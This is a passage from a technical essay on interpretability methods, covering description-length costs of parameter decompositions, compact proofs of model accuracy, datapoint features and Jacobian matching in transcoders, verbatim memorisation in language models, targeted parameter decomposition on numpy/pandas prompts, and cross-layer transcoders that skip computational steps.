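| Whole matrix | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The lookup table's penalty is twice that of the sensible split in the last column, which uses the importance values that the any-subset test requires. So the frequency penalty on its own favours per-example components, and VPD relies on its random and adversarial ablations to limit them. Strengthening this penalty while weakening the ablation losses should produce more components that respond to single examples.

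### Grouping subcomponents by description length

Bushnaq and colleagues also count bits when they group subcomponents into larger components. A group is important at a position if any of its members is. For $k$ groups, the cost is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,\big(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i\big)$$

where $s_i$ is the number of positions that need group $i$, $r_i$ is its total rank and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. They explain the terms by imagining two kinds of reader. One has the full dictionary and needs only the names of the active groups, at $\log_2 k$ bits each. The other has a description of one input and needs the active matrices written out, which takes more space when their rank is higher.

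Take two rank-one subcomponents that are equally common, and let $q$ be the chance that one is important when the other is. Merging them reduces the number of groups we have to name, but we then have to write out both whenever either is important. If there are many groups, merging lowers the cost when

$$\alpha < \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}$$

With 9,972 groups and $q = 0.5$, merging shortens the description if $\alpha$ is below about 6.6. With $q = 0.9$, the limit is about 60. The choice of $\alpha$ therefore determines how often two subcomponents must appear together before they count as one component.

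The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges pairs at random, strongly favouring the merges that leave the description shortest. It continues until one group remains, then goes back to the stage where further merging stopped shortening the description. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune $\alpha$ carefully, and they rarely used the groups in their analyses because they could usually interpret the individual subcomponents. The method compares importance only at the same position in the text, so it can't join two parts of a circuit that always act on different tokens.

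This description length also leaves out the dictionary, again because the dictionary is counted only once and becomes negligible on a large dataset. For a lookup table with one component of 24 pieces at each of a million positions, the length per position is about $20 + 24\alpha$. For VPD's ungrouped subcomponents, it is about $2{,}720 + 205\alpha$, which is higher for any nonnegative $\alpha$. We can leave out the dictionary when we are only grouping subcomponents that have already passed the ablation tests, but we would have to include it to compare whole decompositions.

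### Whether to count the importance network

Our count for VPD also omitted the network that predicts causal importance. Its transformer layers have about 400 million weights, roughly 14 times as many as the 24 matrices, and its input and output layers add roughly another 136 million. At 16 bits per weight, the transformer layers alone take 6.4 billion bits, three times as much as the rest of VPD's description. The total would still be well below the minimum for the lookup table, but most of it would describe the predictor.

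There is a good argument for leaving the importance network out of the count. Ayonrinde and colleagues count an autoencoder's decoder but not its encoder, because someone who receives the active entries can rebuild the activations without the encoder. Similarly, once we have used 1,440 bits to list the subcomponents that a position needs, a reader can run the model with those subcomponents and never use the importance network. If we also counted the network that produced the list, we would count the same information twice.

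But the list covers only the positions we have already examined. To predict what the model will do on new text, we need a rule for when each subcomponent matters, and the only complete rule VPD provides is the importance network. The lookup table has the same gap, more obviously. Its components are useless until something recognises which example it was given, and recognising the example is nearly all of the computation. The importance network also needs the original model's activations, so we have to run the model we are explaining before we can find out which parts of it to use.

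I think a list is enough to describe how the model handled a particular set of passages, but for a claim about how the model works in general, we should count the length of the rule. The list becomes longer than the predictor's transformer layers after about 4.5 million positions anyway. We don't know how large the rule has to be. Bushnaq and colleagues usually make the predictor between half and twice as deep as the model under study, and they say they haven't investigated this choice as much as some others. Training much smaller predictors for the same subcomponents would show how much worse the reconstruction gets. If a small one did nearly as well, the objection would be much weaker.

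### Short proofs and brute force

The trade-off between length and accuracy also arises outside network decomposition. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use explanations to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations used to calculate the bound.

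The simplest proof, the brute-force baseline, runs the model on all $64^4$ inputs (about 16.8 million) and counts the correct answers. It gives the exact accuracy but treats the model as a black box, much like a lookup table that covers every possible input. Its only flaw is its length, and a language model has far too many possible inputs to check.

To shorten the proof, Gross and colleagues had to understand the model. They found that it gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and then copies the numbers it attends to. Their first shorter proof splits the model into the part that sets the attention, the part that copies, and a direct path from the last number to the output. They showed that if the model is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers in each, it must also be right on mixtures of those sequences. The number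 of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation, such as the finding that the attention scores depend almost entirely on the size of the number.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% | $2^{14}$ |
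| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |

The last column gives the number of values we would still have to look up to describe the model's behaviour if the explanation's claims about its structure are right. For brute force, this is $2^{30}$, the size of a complete table of outputs, with one score for each of the 64 possible answers on each of the 16.8 million inputs. The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Most of what the model does on this task therefore follows from a short explanation.

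A short but wrong explanation also weakens the guarantee, because the proof assumes that whatever the explanation leaves out behaves as badly as possible, as in an adversarial ablation. Gross and colleagues compared proofs that treat the attention scores as a rank-one matrix. The guarantees tended to be better for models whose scores were closer to rank one, even when the proofs were equally long, which is evidence that the guarantee measures accuracy separately from length.

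Assuming the worst case causes the same problem here as in the any-subset test. Small errors in different parts of the model may cancel in practice, but unless we can show why they cancel, the proof has to add them up. In some of the sub-cubic proofs, the guaranteed accuracy fell to about 0.0003%, although the models were right more than 99.9% of the time. A poor guarantee may therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, or only that the model contains noise that nobody can describe briefly. Gross and colleagues, who studied models with a single attention layer and no MLP, describe this build-up of errors as a key obstacle to compact proofs.

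*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) includes compact proofs in a framework for judging explanations by virtues such as accuracy, precision and simplicity. In the paper's description of compact proofs, a program called a verifier takes the model's weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed level of performance. A better explanation gives a tighter guarantee, a shorter calculation or both. The explanation can come from any method, so in principle we could give the verifier a parameter decomposition. A lookup table would help little, because the verifier would still have to check the inputs one at a time.

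### Short weights and short computations

A proof's length reflects the work needed to follow the model from input to output. VPD instead minimises the description length of the weights that the model uses on an input. Bushnaq and colleagues call this "merely a proxy" for the description length of the computation, which also includes what the nonlinearities do with the weights' outputs.

Two small networks show the difference. Each has two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and two ReLU neurons. The neurons compute $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $\text{ReLU}(y)$ in the first network, and $\text{ReLU}(x+y)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x-y)$ in the second. We can split the first weight matrix of either network into two rank-one subcomponents, one that reads $x$ and one that reads $y$. The two descriptions have the same L0 and contain equally many numbers. But in the first network we can study each subcomponent by itself, while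 in the second, whether each neuron is on depends on both inputs.

With 205 active subcomponents, nearly 21,000 pairs might interact in this way. Bushnaq and colleagues did a preliminary study of how subcomponents combine at their language model's neurons. It suggested the interactions may be simpler than the worst case, but they say this is far from definitive evidence. They also have no reason to think the rank limit and the frequency penalty are the best stand-ins for a short computation.

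## Deciding whether a single-example component belongs to the network

Counting bits penalises every component that serves a single example, including those a correct description needs. If a network has memorised a software licence word for word, an accurate description has to contain that licence. So when a component matters on only one example, we need to know whether the network stores that example or the component is an artefact of the decomposition. Olah uses the term "datapoint feature" for a learned unit that detects one particular input and produces the output for it.

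### A transcoder that memorises a repeated point

Olah's experiment starts with the absolute-value network, a layer that has memorised nothing and has two ReLU neurons for each coordinate. In the training inputs, each coordinate is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these inputs learns almost exactly the right units, each of which responds to either positive or negative values of one coordinate.

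Olah then repeats a single point, $p = (1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$. In the light case, 5% of the inputs are $p$ and the others are as before. The layer itself doesn't change and still treats $p$ like any other input, but the transcoder now learns an additional unit:

$$y \mathrel{+}= p\,\text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b)$$

For example, with $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the unit has an activation of 1 on $p$ and outputs $p$. Its activation is 0 whenever the first three coordinates sum to 2 or less.

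The ordinary units for those three coordinates also have to change, or the transcoder would output 2 for each coordinate instead of 1. In Olah's run, they rotate until they no longer respond to $p$. Suppose, with made-up weights, that the unit for $\text{ReLU}(x_1)$ takes $x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac12 x_3$ as its input instead of $x_1$, and the units for the other two coordinates change in the same way. All three are now inactive on $p$, and $(1,0,0)$ still gives $(1,0,0)$. But $(1,1,0)$ gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$, and $(-1,0,0)$ gives $(1,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, so the transcoder handles $p$ with one unit instead of three but makes errors on other inputs.

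According to Olah, a transcoder invents a datapoint feature only if the point is repeated in its training data and training penalises active units. When he varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, their product determined whether datapoint features appeared. We would expect this if the feature replaces three active units with one. Suppose a share $q$ of the inputs is the repeated point $p$, and each active unit adds a penalty $s$. The replacement then lowers the average penalty per input by $2qs$, so halving the repetition and doubling the penalty leaves the reduction unchanged.

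To detect these units, he measures how much better a unit's output on $p$ explains the whole of $p$ than any one of its three coordinates:

$$m(f,p) = \text{ReLU}\Big(y_f(p)\cdot\hat p - \max_{j\le 3}\, y_f(p)\cdot e_j\Big)$$

Here $y_f(p)$ is what unit $f$ contributes to the output on $p$, $\hat p$ is $p$ scaled to length 1, and $e_j$ is the unit vector for coordinate $j$. The datapoint feature outputs $(1,1,1)$, so it scores $1.73 - 1 = 0.73$. An ordinary unit outputs $(1,0,0)$ and scores zero, because $0.58 - 1$ is negative. The transcoder's memorisation is the sum of the scores of all its units. Olah calls the measure crude. It requires us to know the repeated point and the correct units in advance, so we can't use it to search a language model's transcoder for datapoint features nobody suspects.

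### How the Jacobian exposes the extra unit

The transcoder's output on $p$ is correct, so we have to look at how the output depends on the input. The Jacobian is the matrix that records how much each output changes when we change each input slightly. At $p$, for the first three coordinates, the layer and the datapoint feature with $\lambda = 1$ have these Jacobians:

$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

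Raising $x_1$ raises only $y_1$ in the layer, but it raises all three outputs in the transcoder. Changing $\lambda$ doesn't remove this error, because the squared difference between the two Jacobians is $3(1-\lambda)^2 + 6\lambda^2$, which never falls below 2. The difference can't reach zero because a single active ReLU unit always has a rank-one Jacobian, and the layer's has rank three here.

Olah prefers to compare Jacobians rather than weights because reordering or rescaling a layer's neurons changes its weights but not what it does. The Jacobian of a ReLU layer is the sum, over the active neurons, of each neuron's output weights times its input weights, so neither change affects it. It also depends on which neurons are active together on each input.

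His remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference to the training loss:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2$$

Computing this directly is expensive. In a model with 2,560-dimensional activations, each Jacobian has about 6.6 million entries, and there is a new one at every position in the text. But we can estimate the difference by multiplying both matrices by a random vector $v$:

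$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\, K\,\|J_{\text{MLP}}v - J_{\text{transcoder}}v\|^2$$

The constant $K$ corrects for the length of $v$ and equals 1 when each entry of $v$ is randomly chosen to be 1 or −1. The equation holds because products of two different entries of $v$ average to zero, which leaves only the squared entries of the matrix. For the two matrices above, the six off-diagonal entries differ by 1, so the exact answer is 6. If all three signs in $v$ agree, the estimate is 12, and otherwise it is 4. Two of the eight possible vectors have matching signs, so the average is $(2\cdot12 + 6\cdot4)/8 = 6$.

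In the toy experiment, Jacobian matching removed the datapoint feature. The ordinary units for the three coordinates remained slightly rotated.

A transcoder could also keep its datapoint feature for the output and match the network's Jacobian artificially, by adding units that are barely active. Olah observed such units, which had large weights, and therefore large gradients, but very negative biases. For example, at $x = 1$, the unit $0.01\,\text{ReLU}(100x - 99.99)$ has an activation of 0.01 and adds only 0.0001 to the output, but it adds 1 to the Jacobian. A penalty on total activation is tiny for this unit, whereas L0 counts it the same as any other active unit.

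Olah found that penalising the hyperbolic tangent of each activation helped considerably, because the function levels off and so comes closer to counting active units. But it is nearly linear close to zero, so very small activations still incur little penalty. He also suggests penalising what each unit adds to the Jacobian, which we can calculate from the lengths of its input and output weight vectors.

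Even a transcoder that has learned the network's real features shouldn't match the Jacobian perfectly if the network uses superposition. Suppose a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other features. When only that feature is active, Olah expects one large singular value for it and nine small ones for the other features. To match the nine small values, the transcoder would need to model interference that has nothing to do with the current input.

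Olah compares these results to a colleague's early findings at a lab meeting and has low confidence in every claim. The experiment has one layer, a known target and one repeated point. It shows that a transcoder can memorise something the network didn't, but not how often this happens in language models.

### Jacobians of language-model transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, made the same comparison in real models. They separated a transcoder's neuron features, which read and write nearly the same directions as a single MLP neuron (cosine similarity above 0.7 for both), from its other units. At one layer of Gemma 3 4B, an open language model from Google, the full transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while the other units alone reached only about 0.05.

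The similarity of 0.3 is better judged against the MLP's own neurons than against a perfect score of 1. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept the same number of the MLP's most active neurons, the similarity in late layers was only 0.1 to 0.2 higher. Still, the units that match no neuron account for very little of how the MLP responds to small changes, so the Jacobian gives us little reason to think they are parts of the network, though it doesn't show that they are all invented. The researchers tested only small changes, not interventions, and they found some units for the colour red that combine two to four neurons, each of which also responds to unrelated things.

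Shabalin and Piotrowski's test on bigrams comes closer to single examples. They chose 1,500 two-word phrases, such as "social security", and looked for the unit that best detected each one. In Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder unit's strongest example contained the right phrase for 75.6% of the phrases, compared with about zero for individual neurons. The transcoder therefore has dedicated units where the network has no dedicated neurons. Two transcoders trained by different methods on another model, Qwen 3 4B, detected the phrases about equally well, but the proportion of matching examples was 2.6% for one and 21.7% for the other. If the units copied what was in the network, we would expect the two transcoders to agree more closely. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they are unsure how far the model represents these phrases.

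They also score units one at a time, by comparing each unit's contribution with the MLP's whole Jacobian. In Olah's experiment, this score can't distinguish a datapoint feature from a correct unit, because both score 0.58 on $p$. The datapoint feature contributes a three-by-three block of ones, whose cosine similarity with the layer's Jacobian is $3/(3\sqrt3)$, and a correct unit contributes a single 1, which gives $1/\sqrt3$. On $p$, the difference appears only when we add up the contributions of all the active units. The three correct units together score 1, while the datapoint feature is active alone and still scores 0.58. Testing nearby inputs such as $(1,0,0)$ also helps, because a correct unit still matches the layer there and the datapoint feature is inactive.

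### Small networks that store their training examples

Some networks do contain single-example components, which a lookup-table decomposition appears to find even when they aren't there. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) studied small networks that compress an input into a few dimensions and rebuild it. Each input had 10,000 coordinates, about ten of them active, and the clearest experiments compressed it to only two dimensions.

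In networks trained on a few examples, the directions for the 10,000 coordinates were scattered with no clear pattern, but the training examples landed at the corners of a regular polygon, one per corner. With enough examples the pattern reversed, with five coordinates forming a pentagon and the network mostly ignoring the rest. In between, neither the coordinates nor the examples formed a clear pattern, and the error on new inputs got worse before it improved. For the networks trained on a few examples, then, a description with one part per example would be right, and a description in terms of coordinates would miss what the network does.

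Henighan and colleagues suggest why a network might do this. A language model can store many memorised passages in the same neurons with little risk of interference, because two passages never occur at once. Using a separate neuron to detect each passage would waste neurons.

Adam Jermyn, who replicated the work, also tried repeating an example in the network's training data. Two or three copies made no qualitative difference. When one example appeared five times among 30,000, the network stored it alongside four ordinary coordinates, in place of a fifth. So a network can have a real datapoint feature and ordinary features at the same time.

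This makes repetition harder to use as a warning sign. Repeating $p$ in the transcoder's data produced a false datapoint feature, while repeating an example in the network's own data produced a true one. Researchers often train a transcoder on the same kind of text as the language model, so a licence that appears thousands of times in one dataset will also be common in the other. Retraining the decomposition with duplicates removed can help separate the two causes. If the component survives, repetition in the decomposition's data can't explain it. If it disappears, the result is less informative, because a real memory would also matter on fewer inputs and might no longer be worth a component.

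### Memorised text in language models

Large models may store a single fact in one location, but they rarely store a whole paragraph that way. According to *Guess or Recall?* (2025), verbatim recall of a paragraph depends on many triggers in the preceding text, and these are entangled with the model's general command of language.

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for the connections involved in reciting memorised text. They gave a small model, GPT-Neo 125M, the first 50 tokens of about 16 million Wikipedia passages and kept the 4,047 passages whose next 50 tokens it reproduced exactly. They then shortened each opening until the model's output diverged from the memorised text, which located the point where the model either starts to recite or does not.

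The circuits contained at most 5% of the model's connections and achieved at least 85% of its performance on the task. Circuits that could start a recitation could also continue one, but circuits for continuing could not start one. Circuits that blocked recitation also blocked it for computer code, emails and web pages, while those that caused it depended more on the type of text. At least some parts are therefore used for many memorised passages, so we shouldn't expect a genuine memory to consist only of parts that nothing else uses.

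The examples also show how hard it is to establish that a model has memorised something. Many are short biographies of Olympic athletes that give the date of birth, nationality and sport in a fixed order. A model that has learned this formula could produce some of the continuations without having stored the individual article. We could check by replacing the athlete's name with an invented one. If the continuation stays the same, the model is probably using the formula.

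Another approach avoids this problem by training a network on labels it can only memorise. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers with random labels on 10% of the training images. No rule connects these images to their labels, so a network that reproduces the labels must have memorised them. Such a network is a good positive control, because a decomposition that finds nothing specific to the mislabelled images has missed this memorisation.

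Merullo and colleagues then looked for memorisation in the weights. When a network has memorised an example, small changes to its weights in certain directions sharply increase its loss on that example, but those directions differ from one example to the next. Each one therefore seems to have little effect on average over a large dataset, while directions that many inputs share keep a steady effect. Merullo and colleagues split each MLP matrix into rank-one pieces and sorted them by this average effect.

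At one layer of the language model OLMo-2 7B, the half of the directions ranked lowest by average effect responded 23.1% more strongly to memorised passages than to other text. The top tenth responded 26% more strongly to the other text. These are differences of degree. Removing the low-ranked directions suppressed recitation, including of passages that Merullo and colleagues hadn't targeted, but it also consistently damaged arithmetic and recall of facts. The researchers conclude that memorisation is hard to pinpoint and probably distributed. An ablation that damages more than one example is therefore weak evidence that the component doesn't belong to the network.

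### Targeted parameter decomposition

Decomposing a whole network is wasteful if we only want to know how it handles one prompt. But running SPD on that prompt alone leaves the subcomponents arbitrary in every direction the prompt doesn't use. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, an ICML workshop paper, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) try to avoid this arbitrariness while keeping the narrow focus. They call their method targeted parameter decomposition (tPD).

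Each training step uses a batch of target inputs and a batch of ordinary text. Each weight matrix also has a catch-all component, equal to the original matrix minus all the subcomponents. The two batches treat it differently:

- On the targets, an adversary can remove any amount of the catch-all and of the unneeded subcomponents, so the needed subcomponents must reproduce the output by themselves.
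- On ordinary text, the catch-all always stays on, and training removes random amounts of the subcomponents that the text doesn't need.

Training penalises active subcomponents in both batches but does not penalise the catch-all, so any mechanism that the targets don't use ends up there. Unlike the small Δ-component in VPD, the catch-all contains most of the network.

We can see how this might produce a per-example artefact in a toy model that Vigouroux and Sharkey borrow from the SPD paper. It has five inputs and an identity matrix in the middle, which a full decomposition splits into two always-active subcomponents. When the only target is input 2, tPD finds a single subcomponent, which maps the hidden vector $h$ for that input to itself. The rank-one matrix that does this and nothing else is

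$$\frac{h\,h^\top}{|h|^2}$$

This is the formula for a per-example component from the lookup table, with the identity in place of $M$. The subcomponent is a slice of a mechanism that all five inputs use, although it looks like a mechanism for input 2. tPD recovered the complete identity matrix when the targets were inputs 1, 2 and 3.

In ordinary text, the hidden vectors of the other inputs overlap with $h$, so removing the slice should damage their outputs too. This offers some protection against single-example components, because we can recognise such a slice by checking whether its causal importance is above zero on other inputs.

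Distinct mechanisms can also merge. If two subcomponents in the same matrix always act together on the targets, in a constant proportion, the target data can't be used to separate them. Vigouroux and Sharkey found this in VPD's four-layer language model, using the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model correctly completes with "np" and "pd". Their decomposition contained 77 active subcomponents, while the full VPD decomposition has 1,708 on the same prompts. A component that seems specific to numpy could therefore combine several parts that each do something more general.

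### Checks on the numpy and pandas components

Vigouroux and Sharkey first ran the method twice with different random seeds. The two runs agreed closely, especially on the directions that the subcomponents read, though the directions that the attention query and key matrices write were less consistent. This agreement rules out arbitrary components but not slices of general mechanisms, because the formula above depends only on the target and so gives the same matrix for every seed.

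They also decomposed the model for each prompt separately. Of the 77 subcomponents from the joint run, 69 had a strong match in at least one of the single-prompt runs: 18 only for numpy, 19 only for pandas and 32 for both. The other eight had no strong match.

The more informative experiments used a 12-layer model with 85 million weights outside its embeddings, where tPD found 248 subcomponents. Vigouroux and Sharkey removed each one from the model individually. Some affected only "np", some only "pd", and some both. A few in the last group were clearly general, such as those active at the start of every line. Removing the subcomponents specific to one prompt erased that prompt's completion, while the KL divergence on ordinary text stayed below 0.01. A naive version, run only on the two prompts and without a catch-all, also reproduced the targets, but removing any of its subcomponents badly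 damaged the model's output on other text.

The low damage on other text is partly a result of training, because tPD removes unneeded subcomponents on ordinary text during training. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore tried an edit that training doesn't optimise. They took two pairs of subcomponents, each with one member for numpy and one for pandas, and swapped the directions that the members write within each pair. If the components work as described, numpy should then produce "pd" and pandas should produce "np".

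That is what happened, including when the import lines appeared in natural code. On most other tokens the divergence stayed below 0.1, even where the model predicted "np" or "pd" for a different reason. These were the only two pairs they tried, so the result wasn't selected from many swaps. I think this is the paper's best evidence that some components carry the association itself, though it doesn't prove that nothing else in the network carries it too.

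Networks often have more than one way to produce the same output, and a penalty on active subcomponents encourages a method to keep only one. In tPD, the others end up in the catch-all. Vigouroux and Sharkey look for these backups by removing a subcomponent from the full model and, separately, from a version that contains only the active subcomponents. If the loss is small in the full model and large in the reduced one, something in the catch-all is probably compensating.

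The test revealed many parts that tPD had missed in a toy model trained to copy a number in two separate ways. It found no sign of missing parts for numpy and pandas. But it only works for subcomponents whose removal barely affects the full model, which excludes most subcomponents.

A broader target makes single-example artefacts less likely, because it uses more of each mechanism. Vigouroux and Sharkey also targeted CSS, the language for styling web pages, in the four-layer model. This took about 7% of the computation of the full VPD decomposition and gave 1,638 subcomponents. With only those subcomponents, the model's predictions stayed fairly close to the original on CSS (a divergence of about 0.6) but were much further from it on every other language tested (at least 2). One subcomponent was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. Here, though, the backup test did suggest that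 the catch-all contains some redundant mechanisms. Vigouroux and Sharkey also caution that numpy and pandas are easy cases, since the sequences are short and depend on particular tokens.

### Testing a suspect component

Suppose a decomposition has a component that is important on only one passage. We can start by comparing the Jacobians of the original network and the decomposition, on that passage and on slightly altered versions of it. If the two respond differently to small changes, the component produces the right output in a way that the network doesn't.

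Next, we remove the matching part from the original weights and see what else breaks. Let network A be Olah's absolute-value layer, and let network B be the same layer with one more neuron, so that it really has memorised $p$:

$$y_B = |x| + p\,\text{ReLU}(p\cdot x - 2)$$

In B, one neuron reads $p$ and writes $p$, and we can delete it. A has no such neuron, so the closest we can come is to stop its neurons from reading anything along the direction of $p$. The first three coordinates of the outputs are then:

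| Input | A | A after removal | B | B after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1,1)$ | $(1,1,1)$ | $(0,0,0)$ | $(2,2,2)$ | $(1,1,1)$ |
| $(1,1,0)$ | $(1,1,0)$ | $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$ | $(1,1,0)$ | $(1,1,0)$ |
| $(1,0,0)$ | $(1,0,0)$ | $(\tfrac23,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$ | $(1,0,0)$ | $(1,0,0)$ |

Both networks lose their output on $p$, so testing only that input would not distinguish them. A also gets worse on other inputs that use the same coordinates, while B goes back to taking absolute values and is otherwise unharmed. The Jacobians are consistent with this. At $p$, B's Jacobian has 2 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else in the block, so a transcoder of B should contain a datapoint feature alongside the ordinary units.

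In a language model, the comparison inputs need to resemble the passage, because the model might not use the affected weights on random text. For "import numpy as", we could test other imports, other lines that mention numpy, and other places where the model predicts "np". We should also include unrelated passages that the model has memorised, in case the component is part of a mechanism the model uses to recite memorised text in general. Removing a few random components of the same size shows how much damage to expect from any edit.

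If removing the component harms performance only on the one passage, the component probably belongs to the network. Harm on similar inputs that the model hasn't memorised suggests that the component is a slice of a general mechanism. If performance drops on other memorised passages but not on ordinary text, the memory may be real but shared, and it would be a mistake to describe the component as specific to one example. If performance doesn't drop on anything, the component may be an artefact of the decomposition, or the network may have a backup. Repeating the removal in a version with only the active components can help distinguish these two cases, because a backup in the catch-all can't compensate there. But an artefact would also be essential in that version, so we would still need to find the backup in the original weights before concluding that the network had memorised the passage.

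## Checking whether sparsity has merged, split or skipped steps

A decomposition that memorises nothing can still misdescribe a network if a wrong description of the network's structure has a lower L0 than the right one. The decomposition might skip a step of the computation, merge a general feature into a specific one, or split one feature into many narrow pieces. Its components can still work on thousands of inputs and reconstruct the output perfectly.

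### Skipped steps

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows how a cross-layer transcoder can replace a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits. The researchers set the weights of a small network by hand, so they knew its true circuit. It takes four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each of which is 1 or −1, and works out whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. Layer 0 has four neurons:

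$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. Layer 1 then combines the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

This is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 if not.

We can get the same outputs in a single step. For the input $(1,-1,1,-1)$, take a layer-0 unit that computes $\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$. It equals 1 on that input and 0 on the other 15. In a cross-layer transcoder, the unit can write to both layers, so it can supply $e$ and $g$ in layer 0 and also $i$ in layer 1. If we make one such unit for each of the 12 inputs on which at least one pair differs, every output is right and layer 1 needs no units of its own:

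| Inputs | How many | Active units, true circuit | Active units, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs differ | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| One pair differs | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither pair differs | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The mean L0 across both layers is 1.25 for the true circuit and 0.75 for the shortcut.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 units per layer on all 16 inputs, and it learned a similar shortcut. It reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any layer-1 units. It used eight layer-0 units: four responded to the inputs on which both pairs differ and wrote the intermediate values and the answer directly, and the other four detected matching pairs. A per-layer transcoder, whose units write only to their own layer, also reconstructed everything perfectly, but its layer-1 units read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real neuron does.

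The mistake matters if we intervene on the network. If we remove the layer-1 neuron, the network can no longer produce the answer. But the cross-layer transcoder has no active unit in that layer, so based on the transcoder we would expect the removal to have no effect.

The shortcut has a lower loss because a unit that is already active can write to more layers with little or no increase in the sparsity penalty. If the penalty counts active units, the extra writing adds nothing to it. Some versions of the method instead penalise the length of everything a unit writes, joined into one long vector. A unit that writes with strength 1 to each of four layers then has a length of $\sqrt{1+1+1+1} = 2$, while the lengths of four separate units, each writing to one layer, would add up to 4.

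The researchers suggest measuring the length for each layer separately and adding up the results, so that the penalty for writing to four layers is 4 either way. They also suggest letting each unit write only to the next few layers, but they had not systematically tested any remedy. In the forum discussion, a reader who had tried separate lengths on the Qwen 3 language models reported little change in how active units were spread across layers. The joined length may therefore be only a small part of the problem.

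### Skipped steps in language models

Nobody knows the true circuits of a language model, so the evidence from language models is indirect. The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 units per layer and a target of about 12 to 15 active units per layer. The cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active units in layer 0 as in later layers. The per-layer transcoders, which they trained together on the same data, had similar numbers of active units in every layer.

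This imbalance is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the transcoder has skipped a step. Several layers may build up the same feature together, and cross-layer transcoders were designed partly to represent such a feature with one unit. To tell the two cases apart, we can cut the connection through which a later layer receives an earlier layer's output. The behaviour should persist if both layers only add to the same feature, and break if the later layer transforms an intermediate result.

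The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to very different accounts of the same behaviour. The researchers examined how Google's Gemma-2-2B predicts the word "sell" in a list of verbs in the MIT software licence. Using per-layer transcoders, they found two groups of units, one promoting forms of "sell" and the other promoting present-tense verbs. The verb units were active at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of such verbs, and in none of 20 controls. When the researchers pushed these units below zero, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". Doing the same with a licence they had made up had a similar effect.

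The researchers found no counterpart to the verb units in the cross-layer transcoder. Its units for "sell" connected mostly to units in the first two layers, which suggests that the model looks up memorised text without using grammar. The steering experiment shows that the verb units can affect the prediction, but it doesn't measure how much they contribute when the model recites the licence. The researchers accept that the cross-layer transcoder may be accurate here and that the intermediate step may be an artefact of the per-layer transcoders.

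### Whether new inputs would reveal the shortcut

In the same forum discussion, another reader wanted to see the toy model tested on inputs other than 1 and −1, because they saw the point of faithfulness as predicting what a network does on new inputs. One such input, $(2,-1,1,1)$, is enough to distinguish the 12-unit shortcut from the real network. The real network computes $e=2$ and therefore $i=1$. The shortcut also gives $e=2", but its only active unit, the one for $(1,-1,1,1)$, writes nothing to $i$, so it outputs $i=0$.

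One of the researchers agreed that the test would be interesting but thought faithfulness was a stronger requirement. Two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. They would give the same output for every input, although their circuits differ. The reader replied that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it makes wrong predictions on new inputs.

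That standard is reasonable for predicting outputs but too weak for editing or ablating the network, because two circuits that agree on every input can respond differently when we remove a part. For example, if a model multiplies using the school method, a description of repeated addition would be a poor guide to which weights to change.

Parameter decomposition makes this shortcut harder because, unlike a unit in a cross-layer transcoder, a subcomponent belongs to one matrix and has no separate outputs for later layers. But Christensen and Smith suspected that last-layer subcomponents were writing the right word directly into the output, which would have a similar effect, so they trained with some layers left intact.

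### Absorption

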